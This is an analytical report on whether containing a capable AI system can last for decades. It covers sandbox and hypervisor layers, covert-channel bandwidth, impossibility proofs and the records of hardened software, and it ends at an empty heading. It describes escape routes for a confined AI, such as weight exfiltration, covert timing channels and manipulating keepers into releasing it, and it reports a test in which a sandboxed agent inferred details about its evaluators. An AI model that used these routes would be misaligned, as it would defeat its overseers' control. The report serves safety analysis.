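# Can containment of a capable AI system hold over decades?

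## What does it mean to contain an AI system for decades?

AI containment means running an AI system so that it can affect the outside world, and learn about it, only through channels that its operators allow. Some writers call this boxing or confinement, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats the three terms as synonyms. The system escapes when it affects something, gains access to something or copies itself outside the permitted channels. People contain a system so that they can study or use it before they have good reason to trust it.

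Most containment systems built so far have needed to hold only for the length of a test or a training run. Babcock and colleagues agreed with critics that containment is not a long-term solution, and recommended it for testing AI systems while researchers develop more robust safety methods. Containing a system for thirty years therefore goes beyond what designers have usually intended.

"Containment" and "sandbox" also have other meanings in related work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that grades AI companies' published safety policies, uses "containment" mainly for security measures that control who can access a model, and includes confining the model itself only for the risk of losing control. In this report, the confined system is the main concern, though containment also fails if someone steals a copy of the model. "Sandbox" is used even more loosely,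 and only its security sense matters for containment. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) points out that security engineers use the word for an environment that restricts what an untrusted program can reach, while AI researchers also apply it to simulators and supervised trials.

### Where the idea came from

The problem is older than any AI system worth confining. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data to its owner. Some leaks are obvious, such as a file left where the owner can collect it. Others are not. The program could encode data in the bill it sends, or vary how hard it works the machine so that another program, watching the machine slow down and speed up, could read off a message. Lampson called a path of this last kind a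 covert channel, because nobody intended it to carry information at all. (When information gets out by such a path without anyone designing the leak, engineers speak of a side channel.)

Forbidding the confined program to call any other program would stop every leak. Lampson judged this "quite impractical", since even routine requests to the supervisor, the master program that controls all the others, can leak information. The customer must therefore trust the supervisor, and whoever writes it must find and block every channel through which information could leak. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find all the channels in a system of even moderate complexity. He still thought a trustworthy supervisor was possible, and he suggested an easier alternative for customers who could accept some leakage: limiting how much information the covert channels can carry.

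In Lampson's problem the adversary was the program's dishonest owner, but in the AI version it may be the program itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky made that version famous in the early 2000s with role-plays in which a person playing the AI tried to talk a human gatekeeper into opening the box. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined a narrower design, an oracle AI that only answers questions, and found that even this raised considerable problems of control. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave boxing part of a chapter and divided it into physical containment, which limits what the system can act on, and informational containment, which limits what passes in and out. In a summary for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, John Danaher noted that electronics give off radio waves, so a physical container would need shielding as well as walls.

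In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) considered how to contain artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI about as capable as a person at most mental work. They thought the measures in earlier proposals were too burdensome for competitive projects to adopt, and asked what could be built from existing security tools.

### One box, from the inside out

For example, a single server in a locked room might run a large language model that repairs old engineering software. Staff bring in a faulty program on a disk, the model writes and tests a corrected version, and staff carry the result away. During one repair, the model writes a short test program that requests access to a file.

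The model's weights, a file of numbers produced by training, are at the centre of the box. They do nothing until software loads them, but anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model elsewhere. The innermost barrier is meant to stop the model's own programs from reading that file, and the simplest way is to run those programs somewhere else. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took this approach in its testing software. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a design in which the model runs outside the sandbox and a controlling program sends the model's commands into the sandbox to be executed.

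The software around the weights turns them into behaviour. It computes the model's output, finds in it a request to run the test program, and checks whether the keepers permit that request. This layer should stop openly forbidden actions. Researchers have also applied formal verification to it, meaning a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. *Containment Verification* (2026) offers such a proof for a layer between a model and everything the model might change. The guarantee holds even if the model misbehaves, but only if the model's effects pass through that layer. The proof does not cover bugs in the operating system, the sandbox or the hardware underneath.

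The test program now requests its file from a kernel. The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full hardware privilege and separates programs from one another, so a program must go through it to reach a disk or a network card. If the keepers have put the test program in a container, it can access only its own files, but it shares the server's kernel with everything else on the machine, and a flaw in that kernel could expose all of it. A virtual machine provides stronger isolation because it is a simulated computer with its own kernel, called the guest kernel. The guest kernel separates the test program from other programs in the same virtual machine. A program that defeats the guest kernel gains control of only the simulated computer.

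The hypervisor is the software that runs the simulated computer and keeps it separate from the real one. The guest kernel's disk is simulated, so when the kernel reads from it, the hypervisor fetches the data from real storage. Each simulated device adds code that a confined program can send input to, and all such code and hardware together make up the attack surface. A microVM, such as Amazon's Firecracker, is a virtual machine with most simulated devices removed to reduce the attack surface. The server's own kernel (the host kernel) runs beneath the hypervisor and should restrict it to the few files and functions it needs, in case a guest breaks into the hypervisor.

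All this software relies on the processor, which separates privileged code from ordinary code and keeps one program out of another's memory. Some processors can also keep the host out of a virtual machine's memory. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) uses this feature to put an AI agent in one protected virtual machine and the software that polices it in another. An agent that takes over its own virtual machine should still be unable to change the policy or rewrite the log, even if it colludes with a hostile host.

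The paper by Abdollahi and colleagues is useful because it is candid about what must work. The hardware, its firmware and the entire policing machine, from its kernel to its audit service, must all work as promised. Engineers call these components the trusted computing base. The researchers do not claim to protect against physical attack or faults in the hardware's guarantees, or to have closed every covert channel.

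Next is the network, where a firewall allows only a short list of connections and an air gap removes them all. After the security incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out controls designed so that one compromised workload or service would not by itself open a path to the internet. By October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline environments with several layers of isolation. Babcock and colleagues noted that developers may add connections to an air-gapped system to get round a technical problem, and that an air gap does not protect the hardware or the test records from the system inside.

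Walls, locks and shielding keep intruders out and keep disks, cables and radio signals in. The staff are the outermost layer of containment, and only they have the authority to open all the other layers. They decide which results leave, install repairs and are expected to notice when something looks wrong.

Layers help because any part of a containment system may have a zero-day, a security flaw unknown to those who could fix it. Since operators cannot know which layer has such a flaw, they want another layer behind it. In the nested design of Babcock and colleagues, a system can attack an outer layer only after it has broken the inner ones. The exception is I/O. When staff carry a corrected program out of the room, it crosses every barrier with permission, so the barriers give no protection if the program is harmful. Several layers can also fail from a single cause, which engineers call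 a common-cause failure. For example, a processor fault may undermine the guest kernel, the hypervisor and the host kernel at once.

### What can go wrong, and what keepers can undo

The most serious failure is the escape of the system's weights, or of code that can do the system's work. Once a copy is on a machine the operators do not control, the failure is practically irreversible, because they cannot tell how many more copies exist and switching off the original does not stop the copies.

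A system can also act outside its containment while its weights stay where they are, by altering a record or starting a process on someone else's computer. The people containing it can at least cut it off before it acts again. They can repair some kinds of damage, for example by restoring a deleted file from a backup, but other harm, such as a death, is permanent.

Information leaks are harder to judge because they may go unnoticed. Lampson pointed out that a program that leaks information generally leaves no sign of it, whereas one that does its job badly leaves wrong outputs as evidence. Containment could fail this way in its third year and still appear sound in its thirtieth, and the leaked information could not be taken back.

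Information can also leak in. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, restricted its network access and told it to find out how and why it had been deployed. It named the institute, inferred an employee's full name and pieced together a timeline of the institute's research. The researchers tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly recovered the same information by other means. Because they had told it to look, the result does not show whether it would look unprompted. The ability still matters because a system that knows its surroundings can plan around them, and one that knows it is being tested may behave differently.

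Keepers can come closer to reversing the build-up of information in a system's memory than any other failure of containment. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, lists periodic memory resets among the usual boxing strategies. A reset works only if it clears every place the system could have stored information, which is why Babcock and colleagues wanted the hardware restored to a pristine state after each test. A reset cannot remove what the model learned in training, because that comes back with every restart.

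Finally, a keeper may act on the system's behalf. Babcock and colleagues considered an employee who releases the system out of conviction, outsiders who come to spy, and people whom the system manipulates into taking a step that seems harmless. Any of the other failures can follow, and how much the keepers can undo depends on which one does.

### What decades add

Servers wear out in well under thirty years. Every replacement part comes from outside, carries its own firmware and becomes part of the trusted computing base. Eventually none of the original machine remains, and reviewers have to establish again for its replacement everything they had established about the original.

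The choice is harder with software, because installing a patch brings new code into the containment system and refusing it leaves a published flaw in place. Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of security flaws and found that every major virtualization and sandboxing product they looked at had had critical flaws discovered within the previous two years. Over decades, keepers will face this choice many times.

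The staff will change too, as the people who designed the box retire and their successors inherit rules whose reasons they may not know. Babcock and colleagues worried that developers would ignore or disable tripwires (monitors that shut a system down when it behaves oddly) if these seemed to be raising false alarms. After fifteen years of silence or frequent alarms, a tripwire is an obvious candidate to be ignored or disabled.

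Meanwhile, people and AI systems outside the sandbox become more capable, and some may want to steal the model or help it escape. The model itself does not become more capable while its weights are frozen, but if its operators replace it with a better one, the threat from inside grows too. AISI tells users of its toolkit that a more capable model needs a more secure sandbox, so a sandbox that was adequate for the first model may not be adequate for later ones.

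Engineers can learn from a bridge failure and rebuild, but keepers cannot do this after an irreversible containment failure, which makes all of this more serious. The key measure is the hazard rate, the chance per year that containment fails after holding so far. If that chance is a constant *h*, the probability of lasting *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*. A hazard of 1% a year leaves only a 74% chance of lasting thirty years, and raising that chance to 97% requires a hazard of 0.1% a year. The hazard may also change over time, since ageing parts and stronger attackers raise it, while repairs and careful review lower it.

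### One sealed machine or a working fleet

How tightly people can contain an AI system depends on what they want from it. Babcock and colleagues called a containment measure light if it is about as burdensome for developers as adopting a software library, and heavy if it severely hinders performance, development or usefulness. Their example of a heavy measure is limiting the system's output to a few multiple-choice answers. The operators of a single sealed system could accept that limit and leave the system unchanged for years.

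A company that runs thousands of AI systems for paying customers could not isolate them, because its business depends on their being able to read documents, call other software and receive updates. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reflects this. OpenAI contains models in sandboxes during research, but relies on alignment tests and close monitoring when models work inside the company, and on protections against misuse and misalignment when it releases them to the public.

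The chance of at least one failure also grows with the number of boxes. A single box with a 0.1% annual hazard has a 97% chance of lasting thirty years, but if a hundred such boxes fail independently, the chance that all of them last is about 5%. Real boxes would not fail independently, because operators tend to build them from the same processors, hypervisors and procedures. For the same hazard per box, shared flaws make the whole fleet more likely to survive, but they also mean that when one box fails, many others may fail with it.

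## Is lasting containment impossible in principle?

The best-known argument that lasting containment is impossible comes from computability theory, the mathematical study of what programs can and cannot work out. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argued that no procedure can reliably tell whether a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds, will do harm. The proof is sound, but it concerns containment that relies on predicting the AI's behaviour, and most containment methods do not. A more stubborn difficulty is that a contained AI is useless unless some of its output leaves the containment.

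### The halting argument

The proof rests on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly in every case. If one could, somebody could write a second program that runs the predictor on its own code and does the opposite. The second program would loop forever if the prediction was "stops" and stop if the prediction was "runs forever", so either prediction would be wrong.

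Alfonseca and colleagues carried the result over to harm as follows:

1. Suppose that a program called Harm always finishes and always reports correctly whether running a program *R* on data *D* will harm humans.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*, and build a new program, HaltHarm, which runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then performs an explicitly harmful action.
3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful action only if *T* stops, so it does harm exactly when *T* halts on *I*.
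4. Run Harm on HaltHarm. The answer "harmful" means that *T* halts, and "harmless" means that it never does.
5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every program. Since nothing can do that, Harm cannot exist.

Extending the argument from arbitrary programs to AI requires assuming that a superintelligence can simulate any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. It also requires defining a machine as containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm, "and allows it otherwise". Critics have challenged the assumption, but the definition is at least as questionable.

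CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, traced the core of the impossibility argument to a theorem that Henry Rice proved in 1953. The theorem says that no general procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs do. Engineers, however, study particular programs, and properties of a particular program can sometimes be proved, just as Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER added that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, while conceding that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice.

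Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) drew a similar lesson in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They accepted that nobody can check an arbitrary model after the fact, and proposed building the guarantee into the architecture, including a requirement that the system always stops after finitely many steps. Manuel Alfonseca had already expressed doubts about this kind of answer in a Motherboard article (Pearson, 2016), which quoted him as believing that nobody could feasibly make sure a superintelligent AI never causes harm. That may be right, but it is a judgement about engineering and does not follow from the theorem.

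### Boxes that do not predict

A server with no network connection cannot send a packet over a network, whatever software it runs. If the box limits which actions a program can take, nobody has to know which ones it will take. The proof in *Containment Verification* works this way, covering every action the model could return.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, compared predicting a program's behavior with restricting it. Suppose a program may run for at most *T* steps and must never perform some forbidden operation. A sandbox can run the program and block the operation if the program attempts it, which takes about *T* steps. Pérez-Acle proved that any method that always correctly predicts whether a program will attempt the operation must also take about *T* steps on some programs.

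A box may also reject harmless programs, which the definition used by Alfonseca and colleagues does not permit. Pérez-Acle imagined a gatekeeper that runs an AI assistant's programs only when it has checkable evidence that they are safe. Any such gatekeeper that never admits an unsafe program must reject some safe ones. One example is a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. Such a gatekeeper can never certify this program, so it searches forever without performing the operation. Another program searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden operation only if it finds one. It is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved.

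Keepers lose very little by refusing to run either program. They need a checkable list that includes every program they are obliged to run and none that they must refuse, and they can leave the rest unclassified. In simulations on 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the hard cases were adversarial rather than typical. A confined AI might write adversarial programs on purpose, but a gatekeeper that refuses whenever it is in doubt would refuse to run them.

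Real computers have finite memory, so the theorem does not make prediction impossible in principle for them. A deterministic machine with *m* bits of memory and no new input has at most 2^*m* states. If it has not performed the forbidden operation within 2^*m* steps, it has begun to repeat itself and never will. A program could in principle check this, but the check is impractical because 300 bits already allow about 10^90 states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a server holds trillions of bits. Pérez-Acle also proved that a checker that is always right needs roughly as much memory as the programs it checks.

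The system itself would also change over thirty years of operation. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepted that a fixed finite system can in principle be checked, but proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will survive the system's next modification of itself. Operators can freeze the system, or stop it after each change and check again, but they lose generality or working time. Gumbau Mezquita counted boxing among these trade-offs. The result matters less for a barrier whose guarantee never depended on the model's good behaviour. Such a guarantee can survive a change of model, though it lapses if the barrier itself changes or fails.

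### What the theorem still rules out

The theorem matters most when something leaves the box, because the barriers no longer apply and no procedure can determine, for every program staff release, whether it will ever do harm. Staff can insist on programs simple enough to verify, but these may be somewhat less useful. They cannot write a complete list of harmful operations. HaltHarm contains a single explicit instruction that harms people, whereas a real output might do harm only because an engineer trusted a wrong figure in it.

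The theorem also rules out a perfect test of whether a system is safe to release. Alfonseca and colleagues asked whether experts holding a superintelligence in an ideal box could verify that it was harmless before releasing it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has written about AI confinement since 2012, had already answered that they should never release it. Unless the keepers follow that advice and contain it indefinitely, they will have to release it on evidence that falls short of a general guarantee.

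Alfonseca and colleagues themselves wrote that the practical consequence, at best, is an arbitrarily small but positive error rate in judging whether a machine is harmful. Over decades, the risk from even a small error rate accumulates. To use invented figures, suppose that staff release 100 outputs a day and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful and slipping through. Over thirty years they release about 1.1 million outputs, and the chance that no harmful one gets out is about one in three. To be equally safe, a system that releases many outputs a day needs a much lower error rate than one that releases a single answer a week.

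### Information has to come out

The philosopher David Chalmers argued against perfect containment without using computability theory. He considered running AI systems inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak, and concluded that such a world would be impossible or at least pointless. People must observe the systems to learn anything from them, and observation lets information out. The operators would presumably also be able to give the systems more access, and a system that understood people well enough could behave in ways that led them to do so. Preventing this would require keeping all information about people out of the simulated world, but the world's design would itself reveal some. Chalmers thought that a superintelligence that wanted to get out almost certainly would, but confinement still seemed worthwhile to him for earlier and weaker systems.

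The first half of this argument is hard to dispute, since a contained system must produce output to be useful. The second half needs a further premise, that this output is enough to make people or machines outside advance the system's goals. That depends partly on how persuadable the system's keepers are and partly on how much it can send.

Keepers can make the intended output very narrow. Yampolskiy suggested allowing only yes-or-no answers, and one such answer a day for thirty years comes to about 11,000 bits, equivalent to some 230 words of English. But information can also leave through covert channels, which are paths that nobody designed to carry it. Lampson pointed out that noise slows these channels but does not close them. As long as the confined program has any effect on the machine's performance, suitable coding can carry a message through reliably.

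Lampson's remedy was "masking", in which the customer decides in advance everything that enters the channel and the supervisor enforces the decision, for instance by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk accesses. Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that the ordinary channels could be closed with little overhead, but that closing the covert ones seemed to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty", as quoted in lecture notes from Portland State University (2007). According to a summary of the same paper from Purdue University, removing timing channels would require giving every program a virtual clock that depended only on its own activity. Even that might fail, because users can also judge time from outside the system.

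Ordinary bug-fixing does not solve the problem either, because *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (1992) describes a covert channel as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. According to the Portland State notes, the problem comes from shared resources, and the risk grows as programs share a machine more efficiently. Keepers can therefore remove many channels by giving the confined system its own hardware and leaving part of it idle, but this does not remove channels through the hardware's heat, radio waves and power use.

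Keepers also can't count on catching a leak by watching. Pérez-Acle showed that watching will eventually reveal any program that performs a forbidden operation, but that confidentiality is harder. If a program receives one of two secrets and publishes a report, the report should read the same in either case. But two reports that agree so far may differ in the next line, and if one breaks off early, the program may have stopped or may only be slow. No procedure can confirm every leak or clear every program that does not leak, even in a model that ignores timing.

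Keepers can rarely reduce a covert channel's capacity to zero, so the remaining capacity matters. An error-free channel running at one bit per second carries about 31.5 million bits in a year, which is 3.9 megabytes, or roughly the text of seven novels. The table compares this rate with others for sending a 256-bit secret key and a one-terabyte file of model weights.

| Average rate | Carried in one year | Carried in thirty years | Time to send the key | Time to send the weights |
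|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per day | 46 bytes | 1.4 kilobytes | 256 days | 22 billion years |
| 1 bit per second | 3.9 megabytes | 118 megabytes | about 4 minutes | 250,000 years |
| 1,000 bits per second | 3.9 gigabytes | 118 gigabytes | about a quarter of a second | 250 years |
| 1 million bits per second | 3.9 terabytes | 118 terabytes | less than a millisecond | 93 days |

A channel would have to average about 8,500 bits per second to get the whole terabyte out within thirty years. Bandwidth limits can therefore do a lot to prevent the loss of the weights, the least reversible failure, as long as the model stays large and nobody finds a way to compress it drastically. They do much less to protect passwords, plans or a short piece of code. A slow covert leak has no effect if nobody outside is listening and no outside program reacts to the signal, but containment that must last for decades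 cannot rely on that.

### Limits that bind a superintelligence

Some researchers have used the same branches of theory to defend containment. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* (2025), Vermeer and Heitzenrater summarised a report they wrote for RAND, a US research organisation. They hypothesise that computational complexity, information theory and physics limit even a superintelligence, and that engineers can build safeguards based on those limits. They want to make each attack require more time, computing power or energy and to raise the chance that defenders notice it, but they do not expect perfect containment.

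They illustrate this with two people, Alice and Bob, who exchange messages while an AI called AIvan tries to intercept them. As AIvan becomes more capable, the defenders take their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio leaks and adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Finally they turn to a one-time pad, which combines each message with a truly random key that is as long as the message and never reused. Without the key, an interceptor learns nothing except the message's length, however intelligent it is, because every message of that length fits the intercepted text equally well. Most other encryption relies on mathematical problems that experts believe are hard but have not proved to be.

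The example supports the hypothesis when the goal is to keep secrets from an AI. It supports the hypothesis less well when the goal is to confine one, because a confined AI writes the output rather than eavesdropping on it, and encrypting a harmful answer on its way to the reader does not make it harmless. The physical limits apply more directly to confinement, since a system cannot send more than its channels carry or use a network connection that does not exist.

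Critics have replied that human attackers have already beaten many of the proposed safeguards. The Stuxnet worm crossed an air gap to reach Iranian nuclear equipment, an attacker may need only a little bandwidth, and a person with the key can undo any encryption. They also object that engineers would have to keep re-evaluating their defences, which could take years, and a rapid advance in AI would not leave that much time. They do see merit in requiring several people to act together to bypass a control.

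*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay that disputes the claim that computational limits will keep AI weak, helps explain why good theory can coexist with poor security. Theorems about hard problems usually concern exact solutions in the worst case, and people routinely get by with less. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a standard hard problem, yet researchers have found a tour of 1.9 million cities that is within 0.05% of the best possible. The essay also describes how the US National Security Agency got round encryption by intercepting computers in the post, tapping fibre-optic cables and stealing keys. It concludes that the difficulty of the underlying mathematics is often among the least important factors in a system's security.

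RAND's other work is more cautious than Vermeer and Heitzenrater's hypothesis, which they say still needs testing. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control or on how safeguards would interact with them. Physical and mathematical limits make some attacks impossible, but containment also depends on processors, software and people, and those limits don't prevent them from failing.

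### Who holds which view

Yampolskiy is among the firmest pessimists. His *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gathers arguments from several fields that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled. He has still worked on confinement, and with Babcock and Kramar he co-wrote the guidelines that recommend it for testing. Yudkowsky expects containment to fail against a much smarter system, mainly because the keepers cannot foresee everything it might try. Vermeer and Heitzenrater cite the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as an example of the fatalism they reject.

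Bostrom regards boxing as a temporary supplement to giving an AI acceptable goals, and has argued that even restricting an AI to a minimal communication channel cannot fully guarantee safety. Chalmers takes a similar position. Both allow that a box could hold a moderately capable system for a while, but neither gives much reason to think it could hold a superintelligence for decades.

A smaller group thinks boxing is easier than most people assume. In online debates about AI alignment, some of its members have proposed removing clocks, network access and sources of randomness from the sandbox, so that programs run the same way every time, and training the system only on data that reveals nothing about people. They argue that the system would learn nothing useful from any stray bits left over, such as those from a random hardware fault, and that the precautions would barely reduce performance.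 The proposal mainly restricts what the system can learn, and an outside observer could still time the machine. Opponents also question whether the loss in performance would be so small. An AI that knows nothing about the human world might still prove theorems, but an AI designing a better chip factory would need to know in detail how existing factories work.

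## How long have hardened systems resisted attack?

Theory does not settle how long a well-built barrier lasts in practice, but the history of computer security offers some evidence. A few systems that engineers built with unusual care went between six and twenty-three years before anyone publicly broke them. All of them relied on good design, review and repair, without a full mathematical proof. (seL4, a small kernel that has such a proof, is a separate case.)

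### Three long records

OpenBSD is a free operating system whose volunteer developers continually search its code for flaws. They first released it in July 1996, and its home page sums up the record since then as two remote holes in the default install "in a heck of a long time". A remote hole is a flaw that lets an attacker take over a machine across a network, and the default install is the system before its owner switches on extra services. Mark Dowd of Internet Security Systems disclosed the first hole in June 2002, and Alfredo Ortega of Core Security Technologies disclosed the second in March 2007. OpenBSD's founder, Theo de Raadt, still counted only two when version 8.0 came out in October 2026, according to *OpenBSD 8.0 arrives with security record still intact* (2026).

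Two holes in thirty years is an excellent record for an operating system, but it is still a failure rate of between 6% and 7% a year. That is more than sixty times the 0.1% a year that would be needed to contain an AI system for thirty years.

The count is also narrow because it covers only the default install, which runs fewer services than many owners need. In December 2019 the security company Qualys reported flaws in how OpenBSD checks who is logging in. Georgi Guninski (2019), replying on a security mailing list, asked whether the project would leave these flaws out of its total, which stayed at two.

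A bigger limitation for containment is that the slogan concerns attackers outside the machine, whereas a contained AI runs its programs inside it. OpenBSD has done less well against attackers who are already inside. Ilja van Sprundel, of the security company IOActive, compared the kernels of OpenBSD and its relatives in 2017 and judged OpenBSD the clear winner, but still found bugs in it easily. In October 2026 researchers took full control of an OpenBSD 7.9 machine on which they already had an account, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Demonstrate OpenBSD Root Exploit Chaining 37-Year-Old Shared-Memory Bug* (2026). One of the flaws they used was older than OpenBSD, and the developers have since fixed it.

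No single copy of OpenBSD lasted thirty years. The project has issued 61 releases, supports each for a year, and by 2024 had changed or removed every file it started with. Its record shows what steady maintenance can do, but is weak evidence of how long an unmaintained system would resist attack.

The email program qmail is closer to that second case. Daniel J. Bernstein wrote it in the 1990s out of frustration with the security holes in Sendmail, then by far the most popular mail delivery program. He released version 1.0 in February 1997 and the next month offered $500 to the first person to publish a security hole in it (Bernstein, 2007, *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*). Ten years later, more than a million servers ran qmail and Bernstein had accepted no claim, so he raised the prize to $1,000.

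Guninski had reported three flaws in 2005. Bernstein replied that nobody could exploit them because a default installation severely limits the memory of the part of qmail they affected. As a result, nobody fixed them. In May 2020, Qualys reported in *Remote Code Execution in qmail (CVE-2005-1513)* (2020) that the flaws also affected a second part of qmail, and that none of the packaged versions it examined limited that part's memory. An attacker could run commands as almost any user of the machine, though not as the administrator, according to Help Net Security's *Vulnerability in Qmail mail transport agent allows RCE* (2020).

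Whether this counts as a break of qmail is debatable. Bernstein sets a low memory limit on every part, which blocks the attack, and recommends that others do the same. But Debian's standard package did not set that limit. The demonstration also needed 8 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary mail server had in 1997. Bernstein stopped developing qmail in 1998, and it became easier to attack as computers gained memory.

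A games console faces a harder test, since its owner can open the case and work on the chips for as long as they like. Microsoft designed the Xbox One, launched in 2013, to run only software with a valid digital signature. In 2024 two researchers published a way to control the virtual machine that runs the console's apps. This did not permit piracy (Wccftech, *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online*), and Microsoft patched it (Xbox One Research, 2024). The hardware lasted more than 12 years (Pure Xbox, 2026), until Markus Gaasedelen demonstrated in March 2026 what TechSpot calls the first public, reproducible breach of its hardware-level defences. Microsoft cannot patch this flaw because it is in code permanently fixed in the chip.

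| System | In use from | First serious public break | Time held | Who broke it, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD default install, attacked over a network | July 1996 | June 2002 | Nearly 6 years | A researcher at a security company, as professional work |
| The same, after the first repair | June 2002 | March 2007 | Nearly 5 years | A researcher at another security company, as professional work |
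| qmail 1.0 | February 1997 | May 2020 (disputed) | 23 years | Qualys, in a security audit |
| Xbox One, the virtual machine for apps | 2013 | 2024 | Over 10 years | Two researchers, who gave owners control of it |
| Xbox One, the hardware of the original model | 2013 | March 2026 | Over 12 years | Gaasedelen, for the technical challenge and to preserve the platform |

"Time held" means the time until somebody published a break. The Xbox chip already had its weakness when Microsoft shipped it, so for twelve years the console's security depended partly on nobody finding it.

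### Why these records look better than they should

A system that nobody attacks will seem secure. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) analysed a decade of flaws in open and closed software and found that the rate of discovery depended much more on outside factors than on the software's quality. They put most weight on familiarity. Attackers need time to learn a new program, so its first flaw tends to be found late. A custom-built containment system might go a few years without a discovered flaw for this reason alone, but the AI inside would have decades to learn it.

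This objection applies less to qmail, which ran on many servers and handled much of the world's email. It applies more to the Xbox One. According to KitGuru, Gaasedelen was motivated by technical interest and the long-term future of the hardware rather than piracy. Microsoft already let owners run their own programs in a developer mode, which probably removed one common reason to attack the console. Nobody can say how much attention OpenBSD attracts, because its developers do not collect figures on how many people use it.

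These systems are also famous because they lasted. Bernstein counted fourteen security holes announced in Sendmail during 1996 and 1997, and owners of the Xbox 360, the Xbox One's predecessor, broke its security years earlier. Someone choosing a mail program in 1996 would most likely have picked Sendmail. People containing an AI system have to choose their hypervisor and processor before they know which ones will resist attack, so their prospects are closer to those of an average careful product than to qmail's.

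The table does not include breaks that stay secret. In December 2010 Gregory Perry, a former technical consultant to the FBI, alleged that the agency had paid OpenBSD developers ten years earlier to plant backdoors. De Raadt published the message and invited everyone to check the code. Reviewers found and fixed some bugs but found no evidence of a backdoor. De Raadt concluded that somebody had probably been hired to write backdoors, but that these never reached OpenBSD. Nobody could show more than that, even though all the code was open to inspection.

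### How long flaws stay hidden

The best evidence about secret flaws, known as zero-days, comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart. They studied more than 200 exploits, or working attacks, for such flaws. On average, an exploit and its flaw survived 6.9 years after the initial discovery. A quarter survived less than about a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders independently found only about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile.

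The last figure matters most for keepers. If two teams searching the same program usually find different flaws, a keeper who has found and fixed ten has probably not fixed the one an attacker holds. But Ablon and Bogart's data came from human researchers and predate 2017. People who run the same few AI models over the same code may well find the same flaws. In a September conference talk, *From Report to Patch, the OpenBSD Errata Process*, Bluhm (2026) said that "AI rediscovers faster" and listed this among the drawbacks of keeping a flaw secret while a fix is being prepared. Faster rediscovery would shorten the life of secret flaws, which would help a defender who can repair them quickly.

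Software flaws have usually existed for some time before anyone finds them. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimates how long flaws stayed in the code of 11 open-source projects before developers found and fixed them. The average was four years, according to TU Darmstadt's announcement, *Paper accepted at USENIX Security '22*. It was about two years for Chromium, the browser code behind Chrome, and about seven for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. These averages cover only flaws that people eventually found, so those still hidden could be much older.

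*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022) reports that the flaws developers fix have been getting older, partly because the code itself is ageing. Fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes, had not significantly reduced how long code contained the memory errors that fuzzing finds best. The study does not establish how much such tools improve security overall.

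Finding and patching flaws may reduce the number left in a system, but the evidence suggests that this happens slowly. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for signs that years of this work had improved software, and could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a given program at a constant rate. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, studied seven and a half years of OpenBSD's history, covering fifteen versions. They found strong statistical evidence that people reported flaws dating from before the study at a declining rate. The decline was slow, with those flaws having a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. Of all the flaws reported, 62% were already present at the start, and 61% of the code at the end had not changed since then, so old code had roughly as many reported flaws per line as newer code.

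Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD analysis to the 22 years from 1998 to 2020 and added nine years of the Firefox browser. Both became more secure with time. But today's developers did not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors, so the improvement seems to have come from fixing flaws in old code. This suggests that a containment system would be more secure if its maintainers fixed flaws and otherwise left the code alone.

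### What AI search changed in 2026

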